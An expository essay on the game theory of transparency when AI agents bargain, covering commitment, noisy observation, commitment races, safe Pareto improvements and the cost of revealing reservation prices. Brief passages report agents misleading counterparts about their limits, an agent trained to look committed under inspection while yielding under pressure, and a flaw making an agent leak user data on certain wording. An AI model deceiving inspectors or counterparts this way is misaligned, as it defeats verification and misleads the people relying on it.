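# The strategic costs of transparency in bargaining between AI agents

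## Bargaining power, commitment and private information

Two parties bargain when both would gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms. In bargaining between AI agents, software negotiates for the people or firms on each side. The software is usually a large language model, which its owner instructs in ordinary prose and leaves to make offers, answer offers and close the deal. An AI agent consists of text and numbers that another party could in principle open and read. Transparency is the degree to which a counterpart can read them, rather than relying only on what the agent says. An agent may get a better price if it can show a firm commitment, but a worse one if it shows how much it would really pay.

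Agents already trade in this way on a small scale. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. The answers shaped their agent's system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before any conversation. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings on the company's Slack, haggled in plain language and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

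Anthropic also ran parallel copies of the market in which some employees had a weaker model. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. People with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. The participants were volunteers and colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can bargain for people, but it shows little about how they fare against a counterpart that is trying to draw information out of them, which Anthropic names as a danger for real markets.

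An agent may need information that the other side could use against its user. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use it to work out how far the price can rise before the sale is lost.

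### The running case

For example, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent might bargain over an item that costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so any price between 40 and 100 benefits both. The two gains always add up to 60, and the price only determines how much of that 60 each side gets.

Suppose that without disclosure they settle at 70 and gain 30 each. This price maximises the product of the two gains, (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*), and is known as the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. His argument assumes that the parties know each other's limits, so it does not prove that agents without that knowledge would settle at 70, but there is some experimental support. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of language-model agents haggled over groceries, each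 knowing its own limit and only a range for the other's. Across five models, the average price lay within a tenth of the total gain from the midpoint, equivalent to between 68 and 76 in the running case.

The seller's 40 and the buyer's 100 are their reservation prices, meaning the least the seller will take and the most the buyer will pay. A party's reservation price depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if no agreement is reached. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in its entry *reservation point*, describes the reservation price as the point at which a negotiator is indifferent between the deal and the best alternative. If another customer offers the seller 55, the seller's reservation price rises to 55. The gain left to divide shrinks from 60 to 45, and the midpoint rises from 70 to 77.5. The better outside option has given the seller more bargaining power, although the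 item and the buyer are unchanged.

Private information is what one party knows and the other does not. Reservation prices are the standard example, but a deadline, a hidden flaw in the goods or a belief about the other side also qualifies. Game theorists call all the private information a player has that bears on the game the player's type. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, each agent must keep a running estimate of its counterpart's type, including its reservation price and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent gives this estimate to the evaluators but never to the counterpart, and the rules forbid the agent to reveal private information in its messages.

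### Claims and verifiable disclosure

A buyer agent that would pay 100 can claim "I cannot go above 60" as easily as one that would pay 61. Current agents do make misleading claims of this kind. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate how honestly agents spoke about their own reservation prices, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Agents that knew both prices, facing a counterpart that did not, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, and they often misled the counterpart but seldom lied outright.

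Verifiable disclosure means revealing a fact in a form that a party can withhold but cannot fake. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that it is easier to prove something true than something false. He gave human examples: a seller can prove its costs by opening books that a reputable firm has audited, and a tax return is more convincing where the law punishes fraud. Similarly, a buyer whose limit really is 60 may be able to prove it, while a buyer whose limit is 100 can only assert that it is 60.

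### Binding oneself and keeping quiet

Schelling then argued that when the truth is unfavourable, a buyer can still profit from its credibility by changing it. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $16,001 the house would now cost him $21,001, more than it is worth to him. His reservation price has really fallen to $16,000, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

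Such a bet is a commitment, a restriction on one's own later choices that one cannot undo, or can undo only at a loss. In the running case, the buyer's agent might arrange to forfeit 55 if it pays more than 50. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than 105 for an item worth 100. A seller that sees this can take 50 and gain 10, or refuse and gain nothing. If it accepts, the buyer gains 50 instead of the 30 it would have gained without the bet. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he called the idea commitment.

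Schelling's buyer can gain from the bet even if the seller knows that the house was worth $20,000 to him before he made it. But the seller must be able to see and understand the commitment. Otherwise it only restricts the buyer, and it can backfire if the seller has already committed to a high price. Schelling also noted that a negotiator who acts for someone else has an advantage. If a board authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows both facts, the limit commits the agent as effectively as a bet would. An AI agent with fixed instructions is in much the same position, provided the counterpart can verify the instructions and that nobody will change them.

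Manuals for negotiators seem to give the opposite advice. The Program on Negotiation's *BATNA Strategy* tells readers never to reveal a weak BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement", negotiators' term for the outside option), not to bluff about it, and to encourage the other side to disclose theirs. *Truth 10. Don’t reveal your BATNA*, from The Truth About Negotiations, illustrates the reason with an example in which a homeowner asks for at least $225,000 but mentions that the only other bid is $175,000, and the buyer offers $176,000.

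The advice leaves room for some disclosure. The Program on Negotiation accepts that revealing a strong outside option can help late in the talks, and *Truth 19. Reveal your interests*, from the same book as the homeowner's story, reports that negotiators who share their interests improve their results by over 10 per cent. Sharing interests helps when there are several issues to trade against one another. In the running case the only issue is price, so a buyer's agent that reveals a limit of 100 mainly tells the seller how much to ask for.

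Two agents in Project Deal revealed their spending limits without being pressed. One offered $3 for the ping-pong balls and added that its user had allowed it to buy something "under $5". Another, looking for a bicycle, said it could spend up to $100. It later bought one for $65, below the asking price of $75, so the remark did no visible harm, although one sale is not enough to tell what the seller would have asked without knowing the buyer's limit.

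A buyer can follow both Schelling's advice and the manuals' advice if it can show the bet without revealing the 100. Whether an AI agent can do that depends on what its counterpart can inspect.

### What a counterpart could inspect

An agent's system prompt is short, readable and full of private facts. In Project Deal, it drew on the prices people had named in their interviews. A seller that read the buyer's prompt in the running case might find an order never to pay more than 50, which is the commitment the buyer wants to show, but also the buyer's value of 100 and a deadline. The order binds the agent only if the model obeys it and the owner cannot change it during the negotiation. Softer instructions such as "negotiate hard" are even weaker evidence, and a counterpart that reads them may learn less about the final price than it thinks. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively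 had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received once the analysis allowed for their higher asking prices.

When an ordinary program makes the decisions, its source code serves as a commitment because the program will do what the code prescribes. Game theorists study this in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that such a program reveals a player's entire strategy. How much private information it also reveals depends on how the owner wrote it. Suppose the owner is a buyer who values a good at 100. A rule that accepts any price up to 50 doesn't reveal that valuation, but a rule that calculates the same limit by halving 100 does, even though both accept the same offers.

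A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has fixed in its neural network. One set of weights may serve thousands of owners, so it will normally contain nothing about this buyer's 100. But the weights do determine how the model tends to behave. A seller that had them could run its own copy of the buyer's agent, try different prompts and offers, and learn at what point such an agent usually gives way. Weights are much less useful as proof of a promise, because nobody can read a rule such as "never above 50" in them as they could in a line of code.

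Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that this text can reveal capabilities and risks that the final output does not. In a negotiation, it can also reveal the agent's beliefs. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents that were told what the other side wanted described those preferences accurately early in their reasoning. A counterpart that could read this text would learn what the agent knows about it, and probably what the agent was prepared to concede next. However, the text would not commit the agent to any plan written there, because the agent could still change its mind.

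Internal activations are the temporary values that a network computes while it processes a text. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Researchers test such tools on models trained to use a secret word without saying it, a situation similar to that of an agent hiding its reservation price. The readings are fallible, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle could expose a limit that the agent never mentioned, but it could also miss a limit or an intention that is there.

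### What is possible today

In an ordinary negotiation the counterpart sees only offers and messages. Specialists call this black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to prompts, logs and records of the agent's actions but not the weights, and "white-box" for access to the weights and training data. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts limited access to activations as grey-box. Because the terms are not settled, it is safer to specify which items a counterpart can see than to rely on these labels.

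Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that even the external evaluators who test leading models for dangerous capabilities often get only black-box access, sometimes with the reasoning text added. Developers fear that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the weights. A rival's purchasing agent has a much weaker claim to such access than a safety evaluator. An owner can choose to show its agent's prompt, but the counterpart then needs some assurance that the prompt is genuine and that the agent is running on it.

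Exchanging short programs is feasible now, at least in the laboratory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that act partly at random were harder to classify. Success on a yes-or-no question about short scripts does not show that an agent could read the whole of another agent and predict how it will bargain.

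Much of the theory assumes more than this. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information. DiGiovanni calls both assumptions simplifications, and doubts that relaxing them would change much for the most promising ways of preventing conflict between AIs. The model does not require that agents can verify each other's source code, and the paper mentions interpretability tools as something AIs might develop to make commitments verifiable. The assumption of no private information matters a good deal in a price negotiation, because if the seller already knows about the 100, the buyer's agent loses nothing by letting the seller read it.

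## What a commitment gains by being seen

In the running case, suppose the buyer's agent visibly binds itself to pay no more than 60. If the seller accepts 60, the buyer gains 40 instead of the 30 it would have gained at 70, and the seller gains 20 instead of 30.

A limit can also prevent a sale. If talks fail with probability *f*, the buyer's expected gain is 40(1 − *f*), which is more than 30 only if *f* is below one quarter. Part of the risk comes from the seller's costs, which the buyer seldom knows. If the cost were 70 instead of 40, the two would agree on 85 without a limit and the buyer would gain 15, but with a limit of 60 there would be no sale. The limit therefore loses the buyer 15 if the cost is high and gains the buyer 10 if it is low, so it is worth setting only if the buyer puts the chance of the higher cost below 40 per cent.

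### What makes a commitment work

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) summarize Schelling's conditions that a commitment must be irreversible and that its maker must communicate it reliably to the rival. Reliable communication has to arrive while the rival can still respond. The rival must also understand what it sees.

In practice, a commitment works if breaking it costs enough. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer, and the buyer forfeits 20 if it pays more than 60. The buyer would still gain 5 by paying 75, so a seller that knows the item's value to the buyer has no reason to stop at 60. With a forfeit of 40 or more, every price above 60 leaves the buyer worse off than no deal. The commitment also has to bind the agent's owner, who could otherwise close the session and send a new agent that has made no promise.

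An agent may not know whether its counterpart will see the commitment in time. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example of two firms that each earn 6 if both produce a moderate amount. If the first firm commits to a larger output and the second sees this and cuts back, the first earns 7 and the second 2. If the second firm does not see it and produces the moderate amount, the first earns only 4. When the second firm expects moderation, committing to the larger output therefore raises the first firm's expected profit only if the probability that the second sees it is above two thirds. In the running case the threshold is three quarters, assuming that a seller that does not see the limit insists on 70 and loses the sale.

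Misreading a commitment has the same effect as missing it. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test misjudged 12 per cent of programs when their comments were removed. If a seller misread the buyer's limit that often and insisted on 70 whenever it did, the buyer's expected gain would be 35.2, still better than 30. Reading a price limit may be easier or harder than predicting cooperation, so the figure is only an illustration.

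### Noisy observation

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the second mover's observation of a commitment eliminates the first mover's advantage. This is surprising because a signal that is right 99 times in 100 should be nearly as good as a perfect one.

In Huck and Müller's version of his example, the first mover plays tough or soft, and the second mover gives way or resists. The table gives their earnings in German marks, with the first mover's first.

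| | Second mover gives way | Second mover resists |
|---|---|---|
| First mover plays tough | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| First mover plays soft | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The second mover does best to give way when the first mover plays tough and resist when it plays soft. If the second mover sees the choice perfectly, the first mover plays tough and earns 4.80. If the second mover sees nothing, the first mover plays soft, which has a higher payoff against either reply, and earns 3.20. Being seen therefore raises the first mover's payoff by 1.60.

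Now suppose the second mover gets a signal of the first mover's choice that is right 99 per cent of the time. Bagwell's result concerns equilibria in pure strategies, where neither player randomizes. In such an equilibrium, the second mover correctly anticipates the first mover's choice. If it anticipates a tough choice, it will treat any contrary signal as an error and give way. But then the first mover could play soft and get 6.40, so the expectation would be wrong. If the second mover anticipates a soft choice, it resists whatever the signal, and the first mover can do no better than play soft. This is the only pure equilibrium, and it gives the first mover 3.20, the same as if the second mover could not see its choice at all.

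Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose partly at random. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's game, if the signal is wrong with probability ε, the first mover plays tough with probability 1 − ε. The second mover always gives way after a "tough" signal, and gives way with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a "soft" one. Because the first mover occasionally plays soft, the signal carries information and the second mover has a reason to act on it. By these formulas, the first mover expects a payoff of about 4.78 with 1 per cent noise and 4.60 with 10 per cent, so it keeps seven eighths of the value of being seen even at the higher noise level.

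Huck and Müller had students play the game for money. A draw from 100 numbered chips decided whether the second mover got a true signal. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 first movers played tough in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a longer session 9 of 11 first movers played tough in each of the last three rounds. Second movers resisted a "tough" signal in only 16 of 212 cases. They treated the signal as if it were the action, and first movers learned to count on that.

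Other theoretical results are less encouraging. *Loss of Commitment?*, by Schlag and Oechsler, compares several processes by which players might learn or evolve in Bagwell's game. In typical cases, the first mover had no long-run advantage, even as the noise became vanishingly small. AI agents that learned to bargain by playing against one another might also lose that advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment*, published in Management Science, replaces the noise with a small cost of looking and finds that this also removes the value of commitment in many standard games, though players who are less than fully rational restore it. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the second mover can pay for a more or less precise look, and at least one equilibrium then preserves the full value of commitment.

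Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the negative results all require the second mover to be certain, before it looks, of what the first mover has done. Such certainty is rare in practice. If the second mover has some doubt and would act differently depending on what it saw, it has a reason to look, and the first mover may gain from being seen.

### What this implies for inspecting a neural network

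A seller that inspects the buyer's agent with an imperfect tool is in the second mover's position. Suppose the tool is right nine times in ten, both when the agent is bound to its limit of 60 and when it isn't. The seller can accept 60 and gain 20, or it can insist on 70. If a refusal ends the talks, insisting gains 30 from an unbound buyer and nothing from a bound one. Accepting is therefore better whenever the seller thinks the chance that the buyer is bound is above one third.

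The effect of a positive finding depends on what the seller believed beforehand. If it thought half of all such agents are bound, the finding raises its estimate to 90 per cent. If it thought one in ten, the estimate rises to 50 per cent, which is still enough to accept. Only a seller that started below about 5 per cent would hold out for 70. Bagwell's pure equilibrium is the extreme case, in which the seller starts at zero and no finding can change its estimate. A mediocre tool can therefore support a commitment when sellers think binding is reasonably common, even though a much better tool may fail when they think it almost never happens.

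These figures are based on accidental errors, like those in Huck and Müller's experiment. But the owner of a neural network has an incentive to cause errors, and could do so by training an agent to look committed when inspected but give way under pressure. An error rate measured on ordinary agents would therefore probably be lower than the rate for agents built to deceive.

Inspection may also cover only part of what matters. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies this problem in security games, where an attacker can observe a defender repeatedly before acting but may see only some aspects of the defender's actions. A buying agent with a verified price limit and unreadable weights is in a similar position. The limit can work as a commitment, but the seller still has to guess how the agent will behave on everything else, such as delivery dates or how long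 it will wait.

### When both sides bind themselves

The seller can bind itself too. Suppose each side either demands 40 of the 60 or yields. If only one demands, it gets 40 and the other gets 20. If both yield, they get 30 each, and if both demand, they get nothing. Each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, but when they choose at the same time, neither knows what the other will do.

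If each side demands with probability *x*, the expected payoff is 40(1 − *x*) from demanding and 20*x* + 30(1 − *x*) from yielding. These are equal at *x* = 1/3, so each side demands a third of the time. Talks fail when both demand, which happens in a ninth of cases. Each side's expected payoff is 26.7, less than the 30 each would get if neither could bind itself.

The same calculation for a larger demand *d* gives a probability of (*d* − 30)/30.

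| Demand each side can make | Probability of making it | Talks that fail | Expected gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 26.7 |
| 45 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 16.7 |

Bargainers can clash even when their commitments might not hold. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment, and each can later back down at a cost. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, this cost is private information in Crawford's model, and disagreement can occur. When the cost is unlikely to be high, every equilibrium includes some possibility of disagreement. Each side has reason to hope that the other will back down.

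Unreliable commitments can lead both sides to demand everything. Suppose each side can try to bind itself to practically the whole 60, and each attempt works half the time. A side whose attempt fails accepts whatever a bound counterpart leaves it, and two unbound sides split the 60 evenly. Trying raises a side's expected gain from 30 to 45 if the other side does not try, and from 15 to 22.5 if it does. Both therefore try, talks fail a quarter of the time, and each side expects 22.5 instead of the 30 it would get if neither tried. In general, if an attempt works with probability *q*, talks fail with probability *q*².

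### Commitment races

Choosing in sequence avoids the clash but creates a contest over who goes first. The first side to have its demand seen gets 40 and the other gets 20, so both have reason to hurry. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. An agent may commit before working out what it should demand or checking whether its counterpart is also committing. If both commit before either sees the other's demand, they are back in the simultaneous game and may both have demanded 40.

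Transparency affects the size of the demands as well as the speed. Allan Dafoe and colleagues discussed the problem in section 5.2 of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton write in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that if agents can verify each other's decision algorithms, aggressive commitments become more credible and thus more attractive. A program that contains the rule "50 or nothing" is much harder to doubt than a human negotiator who announces it. In the table above, raising credible demands from 40 to 50 lowers each side's expected gain by 10, although each would still want the ability to make the higher demand credible.

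### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can read each other's code can also make conditional commitments, which depend on what the other party commits to, but this does not by itself prevent clashes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both users get nothing. Each assistant may expect the other to run a program that insists on its own user's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists on the opposite one. The best response is then to always insist. Both do so, and no meeting takes place, because each user chose a program before seeing the other's.

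A safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is a change to how both sides play that never leaves either worse off and sometimes leaves at least one better off. For example, two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory might agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would have. Both avoid the damage of war without conceding anything in bargaining.

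DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into the programs themselves. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which bargains as aggressively as its owner likes, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. It first checks whether the counterpart is also a renegotiation program. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If that result is wasteful and both rules select the same improvement, each program plays its part in it. Otherwise it plays its default. The assistants could keep insisting on their favourite slots and still meet in the third slot whenever they clashed.

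But the agents might disagree about which improvement to accept. Each program therefore specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, and a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome that is in both sets. Each set must also depend on the other agent's program. An agent that always offered a modest compromise might end up with it even when its counterpart would have conceded more, so it should include the compromise in its set only when it would otherwise do worse.

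These programs guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example, this payoff is 1, the value of the third slot. The programs do not guarantee an equal split or an efficient deal. An agent that offered more than this minimum might give its counterpart a reason to reject the outcomes the agent likes best. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that there are some beliefs the players could hold under which they will not improve on the minimum.

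The guarantee is weak in ordinary price haggling. In the running case, every price between 40 and 100 is efficient, and the worst of these for either side leaves it with nothing, the same as if talks fail. The guarantee matters when failure is worse than giving in completely. In the *Costly War* example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two nations are dividing a territory worth 100, and if they disagree, they go to war and each lose 50. Renegotiation programs would ensure that neither does worse than if it had given up the whole territory. A commercial dispute that would end in expensive litigation is similar.

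The proof assumes that the owners choose their programs independently, that the programs can read each other perfectly, and that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else. Macé and colleagues think the result extends easily to private information, using commitments that reveal the information conditionally, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. The proof also assumes that owners choose the more accommodating program when they expect the same payoff either way.

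Another assumption is that neither side expects the other to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate. Macé and colleagues call this mild, since the counterpart would gain nothing by punishing a program for its willingness. But it matters a great deal whether the default demands stay the same. Suppose that both agents in the running case can only trade at prices from 60 to 80, so that the worst efficient deal is worth 20 to each, and that renegotiation replaces a clash with 20 each. Demanding 40 is then never worse than yielding, because both bring 20 if the counterpart demands 40, and demanding brings 40 instead of 30 if the counterpart yields. If both sides adjusted to this, each would demand 40 and get 20, less than the 26.7 it expected without renegotiation. The minimum would hold, but the agents would rely on it much more often.

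Macé and colleagues describe a possible remedy from their unpublished work. A program would use the default it would have used if the other side had been unwilling to renegotiate, and would renegotiate only with programs that do the same. The other side would have to verify how the program's owner chose the default, which could be much harder than reading the program.

### Refusing to observe

An agent can also protect itself from a counterpart's commitment by making sure not to learn of it. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, each agent can do this before bargaining begins by closing the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments. It can also open that channel, bind itself in part or in full, and prepare by thinking or developing new abilities. The agents can act at different times and commit in stages.

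DiGiovanni's reason for closing the channel is to deter the other side from committing first. In the running case, suppose the buyer's agent wants to adopt a conditional program that insists on an even split, but cannot yet prove to the seller that it is bound by it. The seller might meanwhile bind itself to a price of 80, hoping the buyer will see this and settle for 20. The seller gains from this only if the buyer can respond. If the buyer visibly closes its channel until it can bind itself, the seller's high demand cannot influence it and may prevent a sale.

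Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a simple version of this with 254 people in Copenhagen. Two players each demanded part of 100 points and got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. One player demanded first, and in some treatments the other could decide whether to see that demand before making their own. If the first player knows the second will look, the first can in theory demand 99 or 100. If the first player knows the second will not look, both can be expected to ask for 50.

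When the first player could see in advance whether the second player had decided to look, fewer than 40 per cent of second players refused in the early rounds, but more than 85 per cent refused towards the end of the 15 rounds. When the first player could not see the decision, 18 per cent refused on average. The participants gradually learned that refusing helps only if the other side knows about it. An AI agent might need similar experience, or explicit instructions, because turning down free information looks like a mistake.

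Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that the harm to the second mover comes from the first mover knowing that the commitment can be seen, not from the second mover seeing it. In their example with two firms, the second firm earns 6 if neither can observe the other but only 2 if the first firm can count on being seen. A second mover would therefore like to look in secret. This is a serious problem for software, because an owner could let a hidden copy of the agent read the message. DiGiovanni's example of an information channel, a server that both sides trust, might be able to certify that nothing has passed through it, but it could not rule out some other channel.

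DiGiovanni also warns that refusing to look at the other agent's commitments is risky, because that agent may refuse too. If both then bind themselves to demanding 40 of the 60, talks fail just as they do when two demands cross. The model leaves out private information, so it covers the danger of learning too much about the other side's commitments but not the danger of revealing too much about one's own position.

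## What it costs to reveal private information, and what it costs to keep quiet

Suppose a seller whose item costs it nothing makes one final offer to a buyer. The buyer's value *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows it. A price *p* leads to a sale with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1/2. At that price the seller makes a sale half the time and earns 1/4 on average. The buyer gains *v* − 1/2 if *v* is above 1/2 and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 1/8.

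If the buyer reveals its value first, the seller asks for that value or slightly less, and every sale goes through. The seller's expected gain is then 1/2 and the buyer's is zero. The total gain rises from 3/8 to 1/2, but the buyer loses 1/8. Disclosure can therefore help the pair while hurting the party that discloses. Only buyers with values above 1/2 lose. A buyer with a value of 0.9 loses 0.4, while one with a value of 0.3 loses nothing because it would not have bought at 1/2 anyway.

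A vaguer disclosure can help both sides. Suppose a buyer with a value below 1/2 can prove that fact and nothing more. The seller then charges that buyer 1/4 and still charges 1/2 to anyone without such a proof. The buyer's expected gain rises from 1/8 to 5/32 and the seller's from 1/4 to 5/16. If buyers could keep halving the range in this way, every sale would go through, and the buyer would expect 1/6 and the seller 1/3.

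The cost of revealing the buyer's limit also depends on how much of the gain the seller can claim and what limit it had assumed. In the running case, a seller that can make a final offer will ask for the whole 100 if it knows that is the buyer's limit. If the two sides split the gain evenly instead, a seller that had guessed a limit of 80 would have settled for 60, and learning the true limit raises the price to 70. A seller that had guessed 120 would have expected a price of 80, so the buyer would gain by correcting it.

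### Deadlines, beliefs and flaws

Ariel Rubinstein showed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) how impatience affects a price when each side knows how impatient the other is. Two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies a deal's value to a party by a fraction, δ, which is higher for a more patient party. The party making an offer gives the other just enough that waiting a round is no better than accepting. If the seller makes the first offer, it gets (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Bδ_S) of the total gain, where δ_B is the buyer's fraction and δ_S is the seller's.

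With both fractions at 0.9, the seller in the running case gets 31.6 of the 60 and the price is 71.6. If the buyer's fraction is 0.8, the seller gets 42.9 and the price is 82.9. If the seller mistakes an impatient buyer for a patient one, the buyer can accept 71.6, so revealing its impatience would cost it about 11. This assumes that the seller never doubts its first impression. A seller in doubt might ask for more and wait to see how the buyer responds, which Rubinstein's formula does not cover. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1983) even found cases with private information in which a party benefits from a higher cost of delay.

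Revealing a deadline can weaken a buyer in the same way, and more severely, but the effect depends on who makes the last offer. If the buyer needs the item by six o'clock and the seller knows it, the seller can refuse every offer until just before six and then ask for 99. But the seller also loses the sale at six. If the buyer can make the last offer, it can propose 41, and the seller's knowledge of the deadline makes that offer more credible.

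Revealing a belief can hurt an agent if the belief is wrong. Suppose the buyer's agent believes that another customer has offered the seller 80, when no such customer exists. It will expect to split the range from 80 to 100 and pay about 90. A seller that can read this belief can hold out for 90 without lying. A correct belief may be worth showing. If the buyer's agent knows that the seller has no other customer, showing that it knows discourages the seller from bluffing about rival bids.

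An agent can also have a flaw in how it bargains. For example, the buyer's agent might open at 50 and add 10 after every refusal, up to 90. A seller that learns this rule can refuse four times and sell at 90 instead of 70. Revealing the buyer's value at least allowed sales that would otherwise have failed, but revealing this rule only moves 20 from the buyer to the seller. Other flaws could do more harm than a bad price, such as one that makes the agent hand over its user's data in response to certain wording. If the flaw lies in the underlying model, a counterpart that discovers it in one negotiation can use it against every agent built on that model.

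### Being taken for an obstinate bargainer

A flexible bargainer can benefit if its counterpart suspects that it will never give way. In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's model, from *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), each side is probably flexible but might be obstinate, meaning that it has a fixed demand and accepts nothing less. Flexible bargainers imitate obstinate ones by holding out for a while, and the longer one holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate.

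Suppose each side in the running case demands 40 of the 60, and whichever gives in first gets 20. Both are equally patient. The buyer is obstinate with probability 10 per cent and the seller with probability 5 per cent. In equilibrium, each flexible side gives in at a rate that makes the other just willing to wait, and the probability that a side is obstinate, given that it has held out, must reach 100 per cent for both at the same moment. The seller starts with the lower probability, so it has to give in immediately half the time. If it doesn't, the probability that it is obstinate doubles to 10 per cent, which matches the buyer's. From then on, a flexible side expects 20 from waiting, the same as it would get by conceding. At the outset, the flexible buyer therefore expects 30, the average of 40 and 20, and the flexible seller expects 20.

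If the seller could read the buyer's instructions and see that the buyer is flexible, the seller would wait and the buyer would give in at once. The buyer would get 20 instead of 30, and the seller 40 instead of 20. Together they would gain 10 because neither wastes time holding out, but the party that disclosed would again lose. The loss disappears if both sides start at 10 per cent. A flexible buyer then expects only 20 even if it reveals nothing, because delay uses up everything it could win by holding out.

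An agent that really cannot give way benefits from inspection, like any agent whose commitment the other side can see.

### Why silence loses deals

A buyer that hides its limit protects its price but may lose the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this loss is generally unavoidable. Their theorem concerns one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer. Each knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as an independent random draw from some interval, with positive probability density throughout the interval. The two intervals overlap. Both parties are risk neutral, which means that they judge a gamble by its average payoff. No method of bargaining can then meet all of these conditions:

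- It is incentive compatible, so neither party gains by acting as if its value were different.
- Each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would by staying away.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The buyer gets the object whenever it values it more than the seller does, and only then.

The theorem applies to any bargaining procedure, from sealed bids to free-form haggling between language models, because any procedure can be run through a go-between that asks each party for its value in confidence and then bargains as that party would have. If a party could gain by lying to the go-between, it could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure, so it was not in equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both parties report their values honestly, and a proof that rules out these honest equilibria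 rules out the rest. The argument assumes that the parties play equilibrium strategies. Two agents that told the truth when lying would have benefited them more could complete more deals than the theorem allows.

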